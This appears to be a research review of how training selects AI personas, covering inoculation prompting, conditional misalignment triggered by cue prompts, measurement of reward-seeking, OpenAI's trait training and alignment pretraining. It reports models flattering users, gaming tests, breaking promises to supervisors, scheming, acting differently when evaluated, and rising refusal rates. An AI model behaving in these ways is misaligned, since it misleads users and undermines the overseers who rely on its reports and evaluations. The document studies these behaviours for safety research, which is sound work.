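An experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to testing characters. They first taught a small Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on replies written in Spanish and in capitals. Calling the model Bob during that training kept it from picking up Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction would have. The prompt gave only a name, so the effect must have come from what the model had learned about Bob. Calling it Alice was much less effective at keeping it from picking up capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

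### Inoculating against agreement

Wichers and colleagues also applied the method to sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on greatest common divisor problems in which a user proposes an answer and the assistant congratulates them before working through the solution. The user was right in every training example, but the model learned to confirm wrong answers too.

Most instructions that told the model the user was right made it less likely to agree with mistakes later. Such an instruction gives the assistant a reason to agree other than deference, so its reply is weaker evidence that it is a sycophant. But small changes in wording made a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

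Instructions to praise the user, by contrast, reduced the praise the model later gave but mostly left its agreement with wrong answers unchanged or made it worse. If praise and agreement were both signs of a single sycophantic persona, an instruction that explained the praise should have weakened the evidence for that persona and so reduced agreement too. The result fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding of separate directions for praise and agreement. A defender of the single-persona view could reply that the instruction left the hasty agreement unexplained, and that this agreement was enough to select the sycophant.

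The odds rule implies that the more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour, the better it should work as an inoculation. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction did so before fine-tuning and how well it then worked as an inoculation in training. The correlation between the two was 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.57 for reward hacking in one model, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

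It failed in the fifth case. Before fine-tuning, none of the instructions made the base version of Qwen 2 game tests, apparently because a base model does not yet follow instructions. Yet the instructions still protected the model, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the odds rule, where the instruction has to change what the model expects of the speaker. The model may have learned to obey the instruction early in fine-tuning, so that the instruction affected the rest of the training.

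The rule also implies that the protection should wear off. In the invented example, a factor of less than 1.06 per gamed test compounds to more than 200 over a hundred tests. Wichers and colleagues saw preliminary signs of weaker protection after longer training in two settings, but they suspect this happens because training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request.

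### Misalignment that returns on cue

Inoculation can hide a bad character without removing it. Tan and colleagues noticed that models inoculated against the effects of training on insecure code became misaligned again when given the harmless prompt "You write secure code".

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Conditional misalignment* with three training sets: insecure code, obvious lies, and answers in the persona of Hitler. Inoculated models behaved well on the standard questions, but they became misaligned when given the inoculation prompt again or innocent instructions of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning.

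The insecure-code study's educational control dataset, in which users ask for insecure code for a course, has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset gave a significant number of misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues mentioned an educational purpose in the test questions. The original study found no misaligned answers because its questions didn't mention an educational purpose.

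Another common remedy, diluting the bad data with good data, leaves similar gaps. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers laid out as Python code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave harmless replies to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

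The other remedy is to train on good data afterwards. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment with about 120 good examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that code-like prompts could still trigger misalignment after training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, so the earlier repair may have looked more complete than it was because it was tested with standard questions. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues had already seen the same pattern after reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety training made their model behave well in chat but not in agentic work such as coding.

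These findings rule out a version of the selection account in which each persona has the same weight for every prompt. The network seems to learn which persona to use in each kind of context, and the cue can be as slight as a mention of the sea. Within a context, however, something like a character still appears. The misaligned answers were worse than anything in the training data and often unrelated to it, so the cue did more than bring back a recipe or a piece of code from training.

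Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its released models. The small experiments may exaggerate the problem in that setting, because reinforcement learning uses replies that the model wrote itself, usually with written reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on the models' own replies, or on replies that included reasoning, cues resembling the inoculation prompt produced less misalignment, though still some. A developer who inoculates a model against flattery should therefore test it on prompts that resemble the inoculation. For example, the model might start flattering again when a user writes that she could do with some encouragement about her candle shop.

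### A system that pursues reward itself

All of this assumes that the grader selects among characters from human writing. The main rival view is that enough reinforcement learning produces a system that pursues reward itself and resembles no character in the pretraining text. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains the reasoning. It defines a "cognitive pattern" as any computation in the network that influences its actions, from a reflex for closing brackets to a long-term plan. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to high-scoring actions. Predicting which patterns will drive a finished model therefore requires considering both how far each pattern's actions cause its own selection and how probable the pattern was beforehand.

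These two parts correspond to the evidence and the prior in the odds rule, but the candidates need not be characters. Three kinds of candidate can score equally well with a flawed grader:

- A reward-seeker wants the score, or something very close to it.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal and scores well in order to gain influence.
- A "kludge" is a collection of narrow drives, such as passing faulty tests and telling users what they like to hear, that together earn high scores.

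The benevolent persona scores worse than all three whenever the grader rewards something that persona would refuse to do. The sycophant may also score badly on tasks with automatic tests, because wanting people's approval does not raise its score unless the model treats the tests as another audience to please.

For now, human characters have an advantage because they start with a high probability. Mallen and Shlegeris think that current models stay close to their pretrained behaviour, partly because they never try many of the cheats that training would reward. They expect the influence of human text to shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning. Other biases in training would then matter more. For example, a single general aim may take fewer parameters to store than many separate rules, while narrow drives are quicker to use because they require no reasoning about reward.

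Varied training tasks should favour reward-seekers over kludges, because a model that has no suitable rule for a new task can still do well if it seeks a high score and can work out how to get one. The model that exploited five unfamiliar biases fits this argument, but it had read documents describing what its grader rated highly. Without such knowledge, seeking reward would help a model little. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that if developers use only a few kinds of grader, one narrow drive for each may be enough.

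*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, accepts that the original post left out an AI's reflection on its own aims, which might be the dominant influence. It also warns against treating reward hacking as proof of reward-seeking, because schemers and kludges cheat in training as well. Anders and Alex, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (March 2026), divide reward-seekers into those that want reward only for the current task and those that also want it later. They think reinforcement learning favours the first kind, which they consider the most likely, but the leanings a model has before reinforcement learning may favour the second. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), the misalignment of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a drive to do well in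 training and evaluations.

### Which authority a model follows

Until recently there was little direct evidence about whether models pursue high scores or good work, because the two goals lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards good work. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers train two copies of a model on different synthetic documents. In one set, the grader likes a certain coding style and the user prefers the opposite; in the other, the preferences are reversed. Then they give both copies the same coding tasks.

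The difference in how often the two copies use the style shows whose wishes the model follows. In an invented example, the first copy uses it in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, a gap of 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only the user's wishes would produce a gap in the other direction. The researchers put the beliefs into documents because a capable model that found them in its prompt might recognise a test and change its behaviour.

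They applied the method to successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. When the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. Its honesty also came to depend on the grader. On tests of whether it would falsify a log or admit a broken promise, the two copies behaved similarly early in training but very differently late in training.

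A user asked one late version of the model for a random odd number, but the prompt also described a fake grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. A sycophant who cared about the user would have given an odd number.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader, but weaker evidence that the result is unlike any human character. Human writing contains many descriptions of students who write what the examiner wants, and a model could draw on these when it learns to reason about its own grader. The o3 versions also lacked the training that turns a model into a released assistant.

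Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports a milder case in a later model. In coding tasks with exploitable scoring, the model's activations often indicated that it expected a grader, even when its written reasoning did not mention one. Usually this looked like a passive belief, but sometimes the model seemed to act to satisfy the grader. Steering against this awareness lowered the model's reward and changed some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, but it did not produce any serious misconduct. Weakening the model's awareness of the grader should probably have changed more than its style if reward were its main aim.

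### Telling the sycophant from the reward-seeker

Cotra's Sycophant does whatever earns a good rating, so it covers both a model that seeks a high score and one that seeks a person's good opinion. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) therefore treats it as an early description of a reward-seeker. The sycophant in human writing is narrower, because he wants someone to think well of him. The two would behave differently when getting a high score and winning someone's good opinion require different things.

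| Situation | Sycophant | Reward-seeker | Benevolent persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candle-shop owner wants praise, and the grader rewards praise | Praises the plan | Praises the plan | Is candid |
| She wants praise, but the grader rewards candour | Praises the plan, if her approval matters most to him | Is candid | Is candid |
| Developers offer a high reward for conduct they would condemn | Declines | Accepts | Declines |

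The second situation can mislead because a sycophant who cares more about the grader than the user will also be candid. The third distinguishes this sycophant from the reward-seeker if he cares what the developers think. Mallen and Shlegeris call such offers "honest tests" because the developers tell the model the truth about its situation and will actually give the reward. But a reward-seeker may suspect a trick and decline the offer.

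A conversation that nobody will score may not distinguish the sycophant from the reward-seeker. The sycophant would still flatter the user and the reward-seeker would have no reason to, but Mallen and Shlegeris expect that a reward-seeker might act as if it were in training whenever there is a chance that it is. Apollo's method avoids this problem. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward praise for business plans and another that they reward candour, without changing what the user wants. If the model were a reward-seeker, the two copies would reply differently to the candle-shop owner, but if it were a sycophant, they would not. One of the Apollo researchers, replying to a reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, agreed that the method could be extended to sycophancy.

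Traits that the grader penalises also help distinguish a sycophantic persona from a system that only pursues reward. A sycophant drawn from human writing might still seek reassurance or avoid arguments where doing so lowers its score, whereas a system that only pursues reward should drop these habits there.

A benevolent assistant with a false belief can also look like either of them. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a well-meaning model rewarded for gaming a faulty test might conclude that the developers want this, rather than start wanting to cheat. Such a model should stop once the developers convince it that they prefer honest failures, whereas a reward-seeker should continue as long as cheating is rewarded.

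Using any of these tests to correct a model creates a new problem. Redwood Research argues that reward-seekers are fairly easy to notice at first because they take whatever reward is immediately available. If developers keep training against this behaviour, they may produce an influence-seeker, a model that acts to stay in use even if it must give up reward. Like the benevolent persona, it would decline the developers' offer, and it would be candid with the candle-shop owner whenever candour kept it in use.

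## OpenAI's reinforcement learning for beneficial traits

Most research on narrow training has looked at how bad behaviour spreads. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tests whether good behaviour spreads too. The OpenAI team rewarded a model for honesty, caution and similar traits in a small part of its training, then tested it on tasks that had little in common with that part. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether narrow training can select a benevolent character. The model's behaviour improved widely, but a persona that had learned what alignment graders like might have shown much the same improvement.

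### Fifteen traits in twelve subject areas

The researchers drew fifteen traits from recurring concerns in the alignment literature. Several would matter to the candle-shop owner. They define truthfulness as making the strongest claim the evidence supports. "Downside-aware planning" means noticing serious hazards early and proceeding by reversible steps, and "de-escalatory firmness" means staying calm in a conflict without giving in. Others concern fairness to third parties, protection of the weaker party, and corrigibility, which is willingness to accept correction or shutdown. A few, such as fitting a lot of practical value into a short reply, are closer to skills than virtues.

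None of the fifteen is a motive, because a grader can reward only the replies a benevolent persona would give.

A language model wrote the training conversations, each from a description of one trait and one of twelve subject areas, including medicine, law, engineering and creative writing. The researchers guided it towards hard cases in which neither refusing nor giving generic help would be good enough. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP tour in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. The criteria favour the least risky option, such as updating only a few robots that are charging, and require the reply to state the remaining risk.

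These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's standard data made up the rest. The researchers compared the result with a baseline that started from the same model and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on standard data. Some of the reward-hacking experiments first trained the model on synthetic documents to encourage the target behaviour, but this experiment did not.

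### Gains outside the training conversations

On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 60.7 out of 100 and the baseline 40.6. Corrigibility rose from 26.4 to 46.8, still well short of the criteria.

The wider tests are more informative. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 53 public and internal evaluations, covering deception, cheating and health advice, among other topics. These were built independently of the trait conversations, though several of the researchers had helped build some of the health evaluations. The trained model did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After a correction for running many tests at once, 30 gains and three declines were statistically significant. The other 20 differences could be chance. The model also improved on an evaluation of deceptive use of software tools, although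 the trait conversations did not reward good conduct with tools.

A second run was closer to the design of the insecure-code studies because all of its trait conversations were about health. The researchers tested this model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It did better on 17, significantly so on 14, and significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. The table gives the four results the researchers report in detail. Higher scores mean better behaviour.

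| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment questions from the insecure-code work | 84.0 | 87.7 (not significant, p = 0.27) |
| Other alignment questions from the same work | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |

The first row is the most direct converse of emergent misalignment but has the weakest result. The baseline already scored 84, so there was less room to improve than on the coding tasks. The third row is more impressive because advice about symptoms and medicines has no obvious connection to cheating on code.

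A third run excluded all conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations, including some that used criteria written by physicians. So overlap in subject matter can't explain the gains.

It is harder to tell whether the training strengthened a character or a few concepts. A model rewarded for admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis could learn not to claim more than it knows, and this one habit would also make it more honest about failed code. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that many of their tests may depend on a shared tendency towards honesty, and regard this as part of their hypothesis.

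The researchers also looked for such common tendencies in 13 existing OpenAI models by scoring each on 33 alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce but much lower than we would expect if one character controlled all of this behaviour. The strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation between models, compared with 15% to 21% when they shuffled the scores at random. Even two tests of cheating on code and similar tasks did not correlate strongly with each other. The results suggest several loosely linked traits, as the experiments on insecure code did.

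Some of the improvement may have little to do with character. The trait-trained model also beat the baseline on graduate-level science questions (76.2 to 71.5) and on a test of software engineering (30.5 to 23.4). Benevolence wouldn't give the model more scientific knowledge, but the training may have made it check its work more carefully, which would raise its scores on both kinds of test. The reported error bars cover only variation between test samples, so chance differences between training runs could also contribute.

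### The same conversations with a different reward

In the most informative experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same mixture, but graded its replies to the trait conversations for general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of for the traits. This model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations of alignment, health and mental health, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. Since both models were trained on the same difficult situations, the gains must have come from what the graders rewarded.

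One published test conversation shows how the two rewards can differ. A user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, says that no doctor is needed and asks only for some calming films. The baseline lists five films and suggests checking in with someone if things get rough. The trait-trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about tapering off, and then suggests films. A grader with criteria about risk would prefer the reply with the warning, but a grader who checks whether the reply does what the user asked would have no reason to prefer it and might mark it down.

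The formula for penalised reinforcement learning can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benevolent persona warns this user 90% of the time and the sycophant 20%. The preferred reply gets one point, the other gets none, and β is 0.5, as in the candle-shop example. If the grader prefers the warning, training multiplies the benevolent persona's odds over the sycophant by about 3. If the grader prefers the plain list of films, training multiplies the sycophant's odds over the benevolent persona by about 3.7. If the grader has no preference, the odds don't change.

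The actual result looks most like the last case. The helpfulness reward produced no significant gain, and the researchers don't report a significant loss. This is good evidence that rewarding helpfulness does not select a benevolent character, but it does little to show that the reward selects a sycophant.

Several things could explain why the helpfulness reward did no visible harm. In some of the conversations, what the user wants may not conflict with what is good for them. In one training example, someone writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease asks the assistant to say plainly whether a study it cited earlier is real. Both graders would reward an honest retraction, because the user asked for one. The standard data may also have rewarded helpfulness so often that another 5% made little difference.

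Helpfulness also differs from approval. A grader scoring helpfulness can consider whether the advice would work, whereas the thumbs ratings in OpenAI's April 2025 update recorded only whether users liked the reply. Researchers could directly test a reward for pleasing the user by repeating the experiment with simulated users who rate each reply by how much they enjoyed it. If this training made the sycophant persona more likely, the model's evaluation scores should fall below the baseline.

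The comparison has two other weaknesses. The trait graders had criteria written for each conversation, while the researchers describe the helpfulness reward only as a generic signal. Detailed criteria may teach a model more regardless of what they reward, so a fairer control would also give the helpfulness graders criteria for each conversation. The ten evaluations also omitted the study's sycophancy test and all of its tests of cheating on code, where the two rewards might have had different effects.

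Even so, the result implies that developers need to do more than include hard situations in the training data. A model can handle these situations helpfully, by the ordinary standard, without becoming any more likely to mention a danger that the user would prefer to ignore.

### Harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning

If trait training makes a benevolent persona more probable, bringing out a different persona should take stronger evidence in the prompt. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by prefacing each test conversation with instructions to play a persona. The table gives average scores out of 100 on five health and mental-health evaluations.

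| Persona in the prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Bad medical adviser | 14.4 | 33.6 |
| Adviser who gives forbidden mental-health replies | 18.4 | 42.3 |
| Careful medical adviser | 48.3 | 54.8 |

The harmful personas did much less damage to the trained model, as the odds rule would predict. Suppose a prompt multiplies the odds of a bad adviser over the usual Assistant by 50. If the odds start at 1 to 10, the bad adviser ends up ahead by 5 to 1. If training has first reduced them to 1 to 1,000, they rise only to 1 to 20.

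The protection varied between tests, however. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's score by 26 points and the trained model's by 5 on a test of forbidden mental-health replies. On an internal version of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the baseline lost 34 points and the trained model lost 26.

Prompting for the careful persona raised both models' scores by about nine points, so the trained model still responded to instructions. These similar gains fit the odds rule less well, because the prompt should have added less if training had already made a careful persona more probable. The prompt may have worked partly by telling both models what a good medical answer should cover.

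The researchers also fine-tuned models on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. The trait-trained model learned to give bad advice almost as thoroughly as a comparison model, but its behaviour elsewhere deteriorated much less.

| Points lost after harmful fine-tuning | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 35 | 31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 30 | 21 |
| Misalignment questions | 36 | 8 |
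| Other alignment questions | 46 | 7 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | 27 | 16 |

This looks like a narrow habit forming without a change of character. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show that the trait conversations provided the protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of standard reinforcement learning might have done the same. Repeating the fine-tuning on the compute-matched baseline would test this.

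The remaining protection may also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can disappear from answers to standard questions but return when the prompt resembles the harmful training data. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice should therefore also be tested on alignment questions set in a doctor's office.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that personas differ in how firmly training has entrenched them. On this view, pretraining creates a persona, a little supervised fine-tuning can bring it out, and reinforcement learning can fix it in place. They warn that developers might also entrench a harmful persona this way. The same risk applies to a persona that wants good marks, because the entrenchment that helps a benevolent persona resist bad training would also make the wrong persona harder to correct.

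### Refusals and flattery

Trait training made the model refuse more often. Its refusal rate on the alignment evaluations was 23.9%, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In ordinary chat the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is still low.

The largest increase came on a test of how the model responds to users who depend on it emotionally. Refusals rose from 7% to 40% and the score rose from 82.5 to 100, so the graders gave full marks to every reply, including the refusals. Some of these refusals may be wise, such as declining to act as someone's partner, but a lonely user might want more from a benevolent adviser than the graders required.

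To see whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared only the conversations in which neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. Seven of the 20 evaluations test the trained traits, and these raised the average. The gain was about 20 points on those seven and 6 on the other 13. Scores hardly changed on tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning. The comparison may underestimate the improvement, because it leaves out every conversation in which the trained model began to refuse something it should refuse.

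The study contains little about flattery, although its list of concerns includes judging a model by a user's short-term satisfaction. In a blog post about the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues name sycophancy among the behaviours that improved. The paper includes a graph of scores on Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, but neither document gives the figures. The appendix has some indirect evidence from the 13 existing models. A test of harmful sycophancy, tests of factual accuracy and the trait score were among the measures associated with the strongest common factor, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. Models that flattered less therefore tended to do better on the other tests too.

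None of these tests covers the candle-shop case, in which a user hopes for praise but needs to hear about a flaw. The benzodiazepine conversation comes close, but it is a single published example.

### Pleasing the alignment graders

A persona that seeks high marks from alignment graders would behave much like a benevolent one in this study. Graders scored the training conversations for honesty, caution and fairness, and graders with similar standards scored most of the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model that seeks its grader's approval may do well on alignment evaluations, so a good score doesn't distinguish it from an aligned one.

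The helpfulness control is some evidence against a general wish to please graders as the explanation. Helpfulness training would have rewarded that wish too, and a model that had it could have recognised the alignment tests and given the answers their graders wanted. But the helpfulness-trained model showed no significant gain on those tests. The control doesn't rule out that the trait-trained model learned what alignment graders in particular prefer, since the helpfulness reward didn't teach that.

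The coding results also count against simple grader-pleasing. A model can pass the automatic tests on an impossible task only by cheating, so a persona that tried to satisfy whatever checked its work would cheat. The health-only model cheated less than the baseline. But a model might recognise an impossible task as an honesty test and behave honestly to please whoever set it. In a separate analysis of impossible tasks, the main trait-trained model and the baseline misbehaved about equally often, in 49.7% and 47.3% of cases, though it is unclear which figure belongs to which model.

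Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the model behaved well only because it recognised evaluations. This is a serious worry because OpenAI has said that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment evaluation results. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used privacy-protected data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of these, and its average improvement across all 16 was 3.6 points.

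Given the overall average of 9.1 points, the gain on the other 37 evaluations must have been about 11.5 points, roughly three times as large. Some of this difference could arise because the model recognizes artificial tests. The baseline may also behave badly less often in real conversations, which would leave less to improve. At least part of the gain carries over to prompts that real people wrote, but a grader-pleaser might behave well there too if it treated every conversation as one that someone might grade.

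Another possibility is that the training taught the model to hide bad behaviour. To test this, the researchers had a second model monitor its written reasoning for misconduct. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of good cases it cleared. On the scheming test, the trained model misbehaved in 39.4% of cases, down from 68.0% for the baseline, and the monitor's score rose from 0.74 to 0.91. The score also rose slightly on two other tests. This is good evidence against more skilful concealment in written reasoning, but weaker evidence against a wish to please graders, because a model can take its grader into account without writing this down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites signs of such unwritten awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

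The resistance to harmful personas is evidence against a character who pleases whoever wrote the prompt, but a character who pleases alignment graders would resist too. The fine-tuning result is even less helpful for distinguishing a sycophant from a sincerely benevolent assistant. If a character who pleases graders learned that its trainers now wanted bad medical advice, it might give that advice and keep behaving well on every other subject, which is roughly what happened.

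Using a different grader for the tests would solve only part of the problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models with trained characters, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to provide training rewards and to score several of the tests. The researchers then repeated four important measurements with judges from other model families. Chance-corrected agreement between the judges was 0.88 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and the comparisons between models came out the same. The results therefore probably did not depend on one judge's quirks. But if all the judges apply the same standard for a good answer, a persona that has learned that standard will score well with all of them.

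Nobody seems to have directly replicated the OpenAI study yet. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* notes that nobody has directly compared the method with Anthropic's, which relies more on written principles and explanations. Independent tests would be especially useful because developers often use evaluation results to decide what to change in training. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* calls for outside confirmation that Anthropic isn't training against its alignment evaluations, and similar confirmation for OpenAI would make its 44 gains more convincing.

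### Changing what the model believes about its graders

The best available way to settle the doubt is the method from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which trains two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. Its results for o3 show how much good behaviour can depend on such a belief. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without that tool. A late version of o3, before any safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that graders reward finished tasks, and 9% when taught that they reward honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

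Researchers could apply the same method to the trait-trained model. One copy would read documents in which graders reward unrequested warnings about danger and users prefer replies without them. The other would read documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies would then answer people like the one who is about to stop taking a sedative, and the researchers would calculate

gap = (warning rate when graders reward warnings) − (warning rate when graders penalise them)

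In an invented example, a grader-pleaser might warn 90% of these users in the first copy and 30% in the second, a gap of 60 points. A benevolent persona would warn nearly all of them in both, because the danger is the same whatever the graders or users like. A sycophant trying to please users would warn more often in the second copy, making the gap negative.

The documents have to describe a conflict between the graders' preferences and another party's. In preliminary experiments that described only one party's preferences, models often inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so even a well-meaning model might change its behaviour. Using OpenAI's leaders as the other party would make the result harder to interpret, because corrigibility is one of the trained traits and a corrigible model might reasonably defer to them. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable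 than putting them in documents, since GPT-5.5 has recognised such a conflict as a test and sided with the user.

The gap in the trained model wouldn't by itself show the effect of trait training, because 95% of the model's reinforcement learning used standard data, which may also encourage attention to graders. Researchers would need to repeat the test on the compute-matched baseline and on the model rewarded for helpfulness. A larger gap after trait training would suggest that the reward had favoured a grader-pleaser. A smaller gap, with warnings still frequent, would be much better evidence of benevolence than another high score. Researchers would also need to test several kinds of conversation, because a model can ignore its graders when it answers medical questions and still take them into account when it writes code.

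## Training on descriptions of a good assistant

Training a model on documents about its grader can change how it responds to that grader. Developers can similarly train a model on text that describes the character they want the Assistant to have, before they begin rewarding its responses. In terms of the odds rule, they are trying to change the prior instead of outweighing it with feedback.

### Answering as Pangolin

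A model trained only on descriptions of a behaviour, without examples, might not learn to behave that way. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context* with seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers every question in German. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on descriptions of the chatbots, then gave it questions in English and asked for Pangolin's replies. Neither the prompt nor the training text contained an example of Pangolin speaking German, so the model had to recall the description and act on it.

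Training on 300 identical copies of each description had almost no effect. Across the seven chatbots, the model followed the description at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised accuracy to 17%. The task was harder when the prompt named only the company that makes Pangolin, because models then had to combine two facts. The best model succeeded 9% of the time.

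On the persona account, paraphrases might help because a network can learn a repeated sentence as a string of words, but predicting many different statements about Pangolin is easier if it represents what Pangolin is like. Berglund and colleagues left the explanation open.

A further experiment showed how a description can affect later reinforcement learning. The researchers asked a small Llama model to write film reviews as Pangolin, and gave up to one point for a positive review and ten points for writing in German. Models trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Models without that training never earned the larger reward, and their English reviews only became more positive.

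This suggests one way the prior could matter even when the feedback is strong. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model sometimes gives, so if a model never tells the candle-shop owner about the missing wages, no grader can reward it for telling her. However, once the reward had established the habit of answering in German, the habit no longer depended on the description that had produced it, since the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

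### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested descriptions at a much larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. They trained others on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, about AIs that either gave in to a temptation or resisted it. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

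The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had written documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and kept the other 1,503 for a separate check. On those 1,503, training on documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

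Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using data from OLMo 3. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the main set of questions, with a prompt telling the model it is an AI. "At the end" means the synthetic documents appeared only in the final billion tokens. They made up half of those tokens, or less than 0.1% of all the training text.

| Change to the pretraining text | Base model | After fine-tuning and DPO |
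|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Badly behaved AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The documents about good behaviour still made a large difference after post-training, but much of their effect was gone. Before post-training, the odds of a misaligned choice were about 89 times as high in the ordinary model as in the model whose pretraining ended with documents about well-behaved AIs. After post-training, they were about four times as high.

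The odds rule can't easily explain this. If the network were choosing between two fixed characters, the same post-training examples would favour the same character in every model. But misaligned choices became rarer in the models that had read about badly behaved AIs and more common in those that had read about well-behaved ones. The examples may instead favour a third character, an ordinary assistant who sometimes makes the misaligned choice, and both kinds of model would then move towards that assistant from opposite sides. Tice and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that OLMo 3's safety data mostly concerns users who ask for dangerous help and has little to do with AIs that deceive people or seek power.

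More surprisingly, the model in the third row, which was trained on text about bad behaviour throughout, ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can suppress a behaviour more easily if the network already represents it well. They trained each model only once, so chance may also have contributed.

The finished OLMo 3 7B, which was trained without any of these documents, made the misaligned choice 13.6% of the time on the same test. Its pretraining and post-training both differed in other ways, but evidently a developer can get a similar result by other means.

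### A change of policy or a change of character

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs changed the models' personalities much less than their choices. The base models scored similarly on a questionnaire covering the Big Five traits, which include agreeableness. The model trained on documents about good behaviour scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference. The documents also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. The models seem to have learned how an AI should act in a high-stakes dilemma but acquired few other traits of a good character.

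The test also does little to separate the sycophant from the benevolent persona. It covers sycophancy, but the overall score combines this with deception, power-seeking and other risks. In many questions, the action the developers would prefer is fairly obvious, so a sycophant who wanted their approval would choose it too.

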